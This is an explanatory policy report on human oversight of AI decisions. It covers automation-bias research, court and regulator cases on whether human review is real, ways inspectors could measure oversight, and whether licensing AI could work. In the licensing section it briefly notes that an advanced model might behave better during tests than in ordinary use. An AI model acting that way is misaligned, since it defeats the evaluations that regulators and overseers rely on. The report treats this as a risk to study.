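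A field trial can get closer to an answer by comparing outcomes. In *Better Together?* (2025), child protection staff used a tool that showed a risk score for some children but not others. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. When staff could see it, racial disparities in later harm narrowed among children with low scores. So access to a score can reduce disparities in practice, even though people in the laboratory used one in a racially biased way.

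### People, AI and the two together

Results vary so much between single experiments that averages across many of them are helpful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups divided by the normal spread in scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

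People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as an overseer usually does.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the review shows both patterns:

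| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, Green was right to worry about asking staff to check a tool that outperforms them.

The 2024 review covered few systems that generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is worse than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it rests on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone.

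AI agents did most of the work for the new review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and describe this as a sanity check, so some errors may remain. The main finding is more credible because it agrees with the earlier review, which covered almost entirely different studies.

Whether human oversight improves decisions depends on the alternative. If the law or public opinion would never allow a tool to decide alone, the alternative is a person working alone, and a person using the tool does better. If the tool could run unsupervised, the average experimental result suggests that giving a person the final say on every case would make decisions less accurate.

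In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, people made the final decision in this way. Baum and Laux prefer a supervisor who studies a sample of decisions and can stop the whole batch. Because this is a different job, the averages are a weaker guide to how well it would work.

### Trials with language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, which might make their errors harder to catch. Most randomised trials of whether people catch a machine's errors come from medicine.

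In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them, perhaps because they relied on it too little rather than too much.

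Later trials are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of a voice-based assistant that makes suggestions to the doctor during the consultation, found signs of over-reliance. It also reviews a later trial of GPT-4 in which doctors improved modestly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports another randomised trial, in which doctors using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

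Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that helped patients prepare to see a specialist. If the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of doctors without it. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes apart, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

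This suggests that the doctors kept using their own judgement. But the trial did not measure whether they would catch a dangerous mistake, and doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result.

### Timing and explanations

An overseer who sees the tool's answer first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. One remedy, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is to make people record their own answer before they see the tool's. Earlier studies found that this reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on automation bias to language models that use security software.

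Asking people for a provisional answer before they see the tool's recommendation may not help everywhere. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) describes an experiment in which members of the public predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers tested whether answering first made a difference, and found that participants did not anchor on the tool's predictions. Answering first also takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. A recruiter could do this for a sample of 50 applications, but hardly for 10,000.

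Explanations are another popular remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations did not significantly change how well people performed with AI. In their 2026 review, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. But explanations can raise average performance without helping anyone catch errors, if they mostly persuade people to accept advice that happens to be right.

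RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* describes an experiment with doctors that compared local explanations, which point to the evidence in a particular image, with global ones, which describe how the system works more generally. When the AI was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Doctors trusted the AI more quickly with local explanations, whether the AI was right or wrong.

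In another study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from systematically biased AI models, which lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the models also explained their predictions, the drop was only slightly smaller, at about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research that may explain these mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. A recruiter can spot the mistake in seconds if a hiring tool displays "no bakery experience" next to a CV that lists six years in a bakery, but she has nothing to check "low potential for teamwork" against.

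### Training and workload

Warnings alone are a weak remedy. Before the knee study, the researchers showed clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely completely on the system, but wrong diagnoses still misled them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated under their system's influence even though they knew this could happen. Neither study included an unwarned group, so the warnings may have prevented some errors. But these results give little reason to think that the awareness Article 14 calls for is enough.

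More active training might work better. In a University of Washington experiment with biased hiring recommendations, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious biases, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Some trials with language models suggest that doctors benefit more if they have had AI training. However, *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined earlier reviews and found that they generally recommended remedies such as training without bringing together evidence that those remedies work.

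Job experience made a bigger difference in the mammogram study, where the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners. A short course cannot provide that experience. Feedback might help overseers use their experience better, since they cannot improve without learning which of their overrides were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and setting clear guidelines on when to override a recommendation.

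Overseers also need time to check. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that people who verified the tool's output more intensively made better decisions. The harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to defer to it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. These findings suggest that an employer should reduce the number of cases and also make each one easier to check, for example by placing each score next to the relevant part of the CV.

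Faster decisions are not always worse. In the knee study, average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds with AI, while accuracy rose. Orthopaedic specialists without training in sports medicine almost halved their time and improved the most. But the AI in that study was right about nine times in ten, so following it quickly usually led to the right answer. These results do not show how many applications a recruiter can safely review in an hour.

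### Changing what the overseer sees and does

If wrong advice is worse than no advice, a tool could withhold its advice when it is likely to mislead. The knee study identified the confidence levels at which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, and estimated that hiding its diagnoses in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. The estimate comes from a simulation that combined each clinician's answers from the two rounds, so the approach still needs a test with real users.

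In another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that hiding some of the AI's predictions improved results when the person was more accurate than the AI, but showing all of them was better when the AI was more accurate.

People and AI could also do different parts of the job. A hiring tool might extract qualifications and work history from every CV and leave recruiters to judge whether the applicant suits the job. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI that divided the work in some way performed better than others, but the researchers warn that this does not prove the division caused the improvement. In their 2024 review, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and the gain in those was too uncertain to rely on.

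### Planted errors

An employer can directly measure how well recruiters catch the tool's mistakes by planting errors it already knows about. If it plants 100 misread CVs among the applications and recruiters find 60, their catch rate for that kind of error is 60%. The employer also has to count how often recruiters overturn correct decisions, since they could catch all 100 errors by rejecting every decision the tool makes.

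Even experts can do badly on such tests. In an experiment at a machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The reviewers were assessing human work, not supervising an AI system, but like human overseers, they had to notice a problem that nobody had pointed out.

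The result also depends on how many errors the test contains. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, and the AI had marked at least one false finding in half of them. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Recruiters who see a wrong ranking once a week may be less alert than people who see one every few minutes, so they may catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than people do in a laboratory.

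Planting errors regularly could keep overseers alert, as the EDPS hopes, because overseers would encounter errors more often and get feedback. This is plausible, but the evidence for it in AI oversight is weaker than the evidence that planted errors can reveal that overseers are missing errors.

### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of a tool's errors, and their misses are independent, the two together miss 4%. Out of 500 errors, 100 would get past the first reviewer, and 20 of those would also get past the second.

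Misses are independent only if the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error that the first missed than any other error. In practice, some errors are harder to spot. Suppose that 400 of the 500 errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 100 are hard, and each reviewer misses 80%. Each reviewer still misses 100 errors, or 20%. But the pair now misses one easy error and 64 hard ones, which is 13% of the total instead of 4%, even if they never speak to each other.

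Two reviewers' mistakes overlap more if one can see the other's conclusion, or if the same persuasive explanation misleads both. At worst, both miss exactly the same errors and the second check catches nothing new. The mammogram study shows how this could happen, since a single wrong suggestion swayed most radiologists in the same direction.

The outcome also depends on who can overturn a decision. The next table again uses 10,000 cases with 500 errors. The reviewers act independently, and each catches 80% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

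| Arrangement | Tool's errors that remain | Right decisions overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 20 | 376 | 396 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 180 | 4 | 184 |

Letting either of two reviewers overturn a machine's decision catches the most machine errors but produces the most mistakes overall. The Act's rule for remote biometric identification works this way, because a match doesn't count unless two people confirm it. This makes sense if arresting the wrong person is much worse than missing a correct match. For a hiring tool, an employer might do better to require both reviewers to agree before overturning a decision.

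### Rare and serious failures

Average accuracy counts every error equally, whether it is a misplaced comma in a CV or a wrongful arrest. The earlier calculation can change completely when some errors are more serious than others. If each of the tool's 500 errors did ten times as much harm as wrongly overturning a right decision, reviewers would need to catch only 3.8% of them to do more good than harm. The recruiters who caught 10% would then reduce overall harm, even though they increased the total number of errors.

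The reverse can also happen. Suppose that five of the 500 errors are grave. For example, each might be the rejection of every applicant to a particular shop who uses a wheelchair. One team of recruiters fixes 250 ordinary errors, adds 100 and misses all five grave ones. Another fixes 100 errors, including the five grave ones, and adds 190. The first team leaves 350 errors and the second 590, so the first would score higher on accuracy despite missing every grave error.

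Most of the experiments would not reveal the difference between these two teams. They measure how often people are right across many cases of similar importance, and usually test whether people follow wrong advice. As *Trusting the Tool* explains, automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A serious failure may take this form, as with the bakery worker whose application the recruiter may never see.

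Employers can learn little from ordinary records about how often overseers catch rare errors. An employer whose tool makes five grave errors a year would need 20 years to observe 100 of them, and by then it would have replaced the tool several times. Planting 100 realistic errors could provide an estimate within weeks, but only for the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant.

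## Can an authority tell working oversight from a formality?

Since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, European courts and regulators have had to judge whether human involvement in a decision is genuine. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company accused of breaking this rule can reply that an employee made the decision, and a court or regulator then has to find out what that employee did.

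### A credit score that settles the loan

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the case in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. It was also concerned that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring, and the bank usually could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA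 calculated the score.

The judges did not examine whether bank staff read the applications or how long they spent on them. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. An authority could make a similar finding with little effort by counting how many people with low scores got a loan anyway. But this count could be the same for a bank that copies the score and one whose staff check each case and usually agree with it. That difference matters under Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight to be effective.

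In the judgment, the CJEU looked at the whole process, not just the formal powers of the person at the end of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude from this in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that an employer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be taking automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Uber's risk team

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under its internal protocols, these employees were to consider other facts as well as the software's warning, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

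A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021. The drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, as the blog EU Law Analysis (2021) explains.

For three of the drivers, the appeal court found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decision, and saw no sign that Uber had let the drivers give their side. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's employees had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, it concluded that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible.

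The court therefore looked for evidence that a person had affected the outcome, and gave little weight to a written procedure. This approach is useful because an inspector can apply it without knowing whether each decision was right. However, a two-minute scripted call would leave the same evidence as a careful interview, and an employer with 10,000 applicants could not interview them all.

The Ola case was mainly about information. According to WageIndicator, the drivers asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and details of how Ola allocated journeys. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023) reports that such scores and profiles fed into automated decisions about work and pay, and that the court rejected the companies' argument about trade secrets. Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) notes that the court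 largely granted the drivers' requests in all three cases. Such access makes it easier to challenge a company's account of its own procedures, which the drivers had failed to do in 2021.

Uber drivers won the right to information but did not get it promptly. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

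### When nobody looked at all

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and it permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. The original complaint went to the French regulator, the CNIL, whose *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

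Uber has appealed, and the courts have not yet given a final decision (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The company says that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters) and that it dropped the policies in question years ago (quoted in Vimal (2026), *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m*).

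The fine shows that an authority can punish a company for having no reviewer. It sets no precedent for punishing a company whose reviewer was present but ineffective, which is harder to prove. Other recent cases also concern automation more than weak review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit scoring indicators and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' premises.

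In draft guidance that it opened for consultation in March 2025, the Dutch authority argued that human involvement is real only if reviewers have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and use it when warranted. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, separately from its changes to the AI Act. Under that proposal, an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision just because a person could have taken it. In August 2026, PPC Land described the law as still in flux.

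### Proving automation bias

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias (Article 14). Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that this duty should not fall on providers, or at least not on providers alone.

A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but psychological research also links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for their decisions. A software company cannot stop a supermarket chain from giving one recruiter 2,000 applications, and the chain's own duties under Article 26 do not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the training and support deployers owe their overseers must include measures against automation bias, as far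 as the deployer controls its causes.

Enforcing the duty is harder because awareness is a state of mind, and a provider could claim to have complied by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone is not enough. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so someone has to check whether the warning worked. If overseers still follow the system blindly, that could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

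An authority would have to prove that overseers followed the AI system's output blindly. One bad decision is rarely enough, since a careful recruiter can also make a mistake. Repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive, and no established test shows whether an individual is prone to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

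Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter might reasonably consider the shortlist fair. EU discrimination law also depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. If the recruiter accepts the list, an inspector cannot easily tell whether the recruiter showed automation bias or made a defensible judgement.

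A provider that fears a penalty for automation bias could also overcorrect by designing its tool to encourage overseers to reject the output more often. This would harm the employer and the applicants whenever recruiters rejected a good recommendation.

Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement in practice would be the most reliable remedy, but they doubt that lawmakers would require something so costly for every high-risk system. A cheaper option is a checklist of known causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. The draft standard on human oversight already has a short clause on testing for automation bias.

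They also object to the exemption for tools that detect patterns in past decisions. The exemption depends on "proper human review", but the Act does not define the reviewer's role or specify how to verify the review.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask, for example, whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor seeking empirical evidence would watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice wrong outputs, override them correctly and intervene when necessary.

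| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Quick, cheap and similar to existing product audits | Shows whether overseers catch problems |
| Main weakness | Can approve an arrangement that does not work | Needs time and experts in psychology or human-computer interaction |
| Coverage | Auditors can use the same list for many organisations, but it will never be complete | Results from one workplace may not apply to another |
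| Repetition | Unclear how often to repeat it | May be necessary after a software update or a change of staff |

Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an empirical test only if the checklist does not give a clear answer. This would save money, but the arrangements that most need a test may be those that look perfect on paper, as Uber's protocols did. An authority should therefore also test some organisations at random.

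Both methods need a benchmark for "effective", and none exists. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. The lack of a benchmark also hurts honest companies, since a small business that cannot afford a compliance department may avoid a useful tool because it does not know what the law requires.

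As a minimum, an authority could require that the tool and its overseer together make fewer errors than the tool would alone. It could then calculate what share of each tool's errors the overseer would have to catch. It would still have to decide how far above this minimum overseers should perform, and whether some errors, such as discrimination, should count for more.

### What the Spanish supervisor wants on file

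Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guideline on Article 14, which it developed during a pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with official support. The current version dates from 10 December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus.

The guideline lists 32 items of documentation. Twenty-four of them deal with how the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity, and how overseers can monitor this. The remaining eight include:

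- how the provider and the deployer organise oversight, including staff roles, procedures and training
- whether a person approves each action or can only reverse it afterwards, and the procedure for doing so
- how the deployer can interrupt the system
- how the "forced error" function works.

Forced error is AESIA's main measure against automation bias. The provider builds in a mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see how its staff respond. In one example, a system proposes an amount of public aid that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to notice and correct the error. But the documentation list covers only manuals that describe the function, not the results, so an organisation could have every document on the list without showing that its officials catch any errors.

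AESIA wants the mode to run only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could cause a real one. The EU's data protection supervisor would instead insert test cases into normal work. AESIA's method is safer but may overestimate people's performance, because they are likely to concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. An employer could reduce the risk in live work by inventing applicants and removing them before anyone sends out invitations.

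The guideline also recommends that the system record what it proposed and what the official finally did. An inspector could then calculate how often officials departed from the proposal.

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, usually recommends that a person approve every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. Baum and Laux argue instead that a supervisor who studies a sample can protect people better than one who approves every decision. A Spanish employer that reviewed only 50 of its 1,000 rejections might have to explain to an inspector why nobody had approved the other 950.

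### Four things an inspector could measure

The **override rate** is the share of outputs that overseers change. Suppose two chains use the same hiring tool, which gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and recruiters at both chains overturn 300 decisions, or 3%. At the first chain, 250 of those decisions were wrong and 50 were right, so errors fall from 500 to 300. At the second, recruiters pick decisions to overturn at random, so they fix about 15 errors and add about 285, which leaves about 770. Both chains have the same override rate, so an inspector would also have to recheck a sample of the decisions, including some that nobody changed.

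Very short times per case are a warning sign, particularly if the overseer could not have opened the file in that time. Average times can mislead, because a recruiter who glances at every application can have the same average as one who studies a small sample and does not open the rest. The inspector therefore needs the time for each case and a record of which documents the recruiter opened. Even then, speed does not prove carelessness, since the doctors in the knee scan study became both faster and more accurate with AI.

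Planted errors provide the most direct evidence, but a small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors recruiters catch. If they find 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The range narrows to between about 50% and 70% if they find 60 of 100. A shop with one part-time recruiter might need weeks to review enough cases.

An inspector can read the policy that lets a recruiter pause the tool, but should also ask when someone last did so and what happened next. If nobody has ever paused it, the tool may have worked well, or staff may have feared their manager's reaction. A practice run would at least show whether the recruiter knows how to pause the tool and can do it without anyone's permission.

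An organisation that knows what the inspector will measure can improve the figure without improving oversight.

| Measure | How to game it | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Set staff a quota of overrides, or have them change trivial details | Recheck whether a sample of overrides improved the decision |
| Time per case | Disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds, or leave files open during lunch | Compare times with activity in the file |
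| Planted errors | Choose obvious errors, warn staff or assign the best recruiters to the test | Choose the errors, the date and the staff |
| Authority to stop | Write a generous policy but discourage its use | Interview overseers without their manager |

Gaming all four at once would be difficult. A quota for overrides might produce a respectable override rate, but the recheck would show that the overrides were pointless. Using all four together also helps an honest employer whose recruiters rarely override a good tool, because a strong result on planted errors would explain the low rate.

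### Who would do the inspecting

An authority needs staff, expertise and access to records to carry out these checks. By ActuIA's count, most member states had not designated a market surveillance authority by March 2026, though the postponement of the high-risk rules gives them more time.

A designated authority may still lack the expertise to test whether human oversight works. Inspectors with a background in product safety can check for a stop button, but few are likely to have designed an experiment on human attention. Langer and colleagues want researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction to help develop the tests. Spain has an advantage because AESIA has already worked through the requirements with companies, although its guideline still concentrates on documents.

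The record of data protection authorities suggests that enforcement will be slow and selective. The complaint behind the 2026 Uber fine reached the French regulator in 2020, so the decision took about six years, and the appeal will prolong the case. According to PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03% of its data protection cases between 2018 and 2023. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board warned that a growing number of complaints, partly due to AI, was straining the authorities' resources. It asked the Commission for a legal basis for regulators in different fields to share information.

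Sharing evidence between authorities would be particularly useful for oversight. A data protection authority investigating a rejected applicant's complaint may obtain the same logs that a market surveillance authority needs to check the recruiter's work. If the two cannot exchange them, each has to build its case separately, and the employer has to answer the same questions twice.

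## Can a central authority judge AI systems before release?

An inspector visiting an employer can watch recruiters use a hiring tool, but a licensing authority must predict how the tool will behave before anyone has used it. Critics doubt that an authority could predict this well, or that developers would obey it. Some AI companies already have to pass official checks before release, and the results partly show whether these doubts are justified.

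### Could a regulator find an unlicensed model?

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models. They oppose "non-proliferation", under which only licensed companies could build state-of-the-art AI. They argue that a malicious developer would train a model without a licence. Governments could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power, but as training became cheaper, governments would have to monitor more customers.

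Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They also estimate that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Its developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, at cloud prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, and bulk customers usually pay less. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing the most powerful models would delay the spread of comparable models by a few years at most.

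A few years could still be valuable, because if a new model is good at breaking into hospital computers, software companies need time to repair the flaws it can find. The first model with a dangerous ability is also likely to come from a large training run, which is hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell, who study how drug regulation might apply to AI, note that suppliers of computing power could detect such runs. Detection would not stop a developer in a country without a licensing law.

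The enforcement objection is much weaker for hiring tools. A provider that sells to employers has to advertise, so a regulator can find it. An employer that builds a tool for its own use would be harder to detect.

### Licences that protect their holders

Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that licensing would concentrate power. If a handful of companies supplied every advanced model, a security flaw in one could expose thousands of applications. If a model misjudged a job applicant, every employer using it might reject that person instead of each making a fresh assessment. They regard the companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

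Tom Wheeler saw something similar as chair of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he writes that broadcasting licences originally came with duties to promote diversity, competition and fairness. The industry persuaded the government to weaken or remove many of these duties, while the licences continued to keep rivals out. Wheeler expects AI licences to enrich established companies in the same way.

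He also expects "pirate AI". The FCC once shut down an illegal radio station run from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and open models make it similarly easy to use AI without a licence.

The comparison with radio is imperfect because two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so each licence excludes someone. An AI regulator could license every model that passes its tests. The cost of applying would still favour large companies, unless the law exempted small developers, as several of the US proposals do. But that exemption would also let a dangerous model from a small company avoid the checks.

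Wheeler calls Altman's 2023 proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because he supports a new agency and enforceable standards but not the licence. The standards would limit a product's effects and leave its design to the company. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC criteria because it emitted a weak radio signal. Wheeler's approach is close to certification, except that a public agency would oversee the standards and they would apply to everyone who offers AI.

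### What drug approval depends on

Supporters of licensing often cite the approval of medicines as a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what makes that system work. They define approval regulation as the combination of a regulator's power to make a company test its product and its power to decide, based on the results, whether the company may proceed. Each power strengthens the other, because a company that needs permission has a reason to run the tests properly.

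The system depends on conditions that took decades to develop. The table lists four of them and applies them to the hiring tool and to frontier models.

| Condition | New medicine | Frontier model | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | One molecule | Developers and customers keep modifying it | Providers update it and employers choose different settings |
| Companies that the regulator can identify | Sponsors must apply to run human trials | A few large developers, but many companies that build on their models | Many providers, some of them small |
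| Harms that tests can measure | Known side effects, such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk | Wrong rejections and unequal selection rates |
| Unapproved products that are hard to hide | Doctors and insurers control most sales | Large training runs are visible, but later modifications may not be | Sales are visible, but tools for internal use may not be |

Measuring harm is the hardest of these for frontier models. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the true rate among similar patients is below one in 1,000. If a model refuses all 3,000 test requests for help with a cyberattack, the regulator cannot put the same limit on the risk, because criminals will keep looking for a request that works instead of choosing requests at random.

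Testers may also fail to imagine the relevant danger. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

Refusing approval also protects the public less with AI models than with medicines. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and there is little risk that someone will steal and repurpose it, but a thief could still run a rejected model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin with large training runs or data centres, as in Smith's proposal.

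Even a strong regulator can struggle to follow up after approval. Companies that won US approval for new drugs in 2008 made 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 (31%). An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of later testing could face the same problem, and by then the developer might have replaced the model several times.

### Where approval could still work

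Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for frontier AI. High training costs may keep the number of leading developers small enough for a regulator to monitor them all. Approval would also give those developers a lasting reason to cooperate. A drug company earns much of its profit from its newest products, so it wants the regulator to trust it when it next applies. The same may be true of a company that releases a new model every few months.

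The regulator could also gain its powers gradually. The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but did not require approval first. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Officials could likewise learn what to measure under AI laws that require only registration, reporting or testing, before lawmakers give them the power to block a release.

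This history also counts against the fear that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. Europe used to regulate drugs less strictly than America, but it moved towards the American system. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a drawback of the gradual approach, however, which is that drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and a society might not recover from the worst disasters people fear from AI.

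### AI medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices as well as medicines. By July 2025, its public list contained more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for analysing medical images. A central authority can evidently handle a large number of AI products in a field it knows.

Most of these devices went through a procedure called 510(k), which is very different from drug approval. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA calls the result clearance, not approval. It aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

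*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices and found data from randomised trials for only six. Nearly half of the summaries did not state the study's design. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but doctors and patients can check only what was published.

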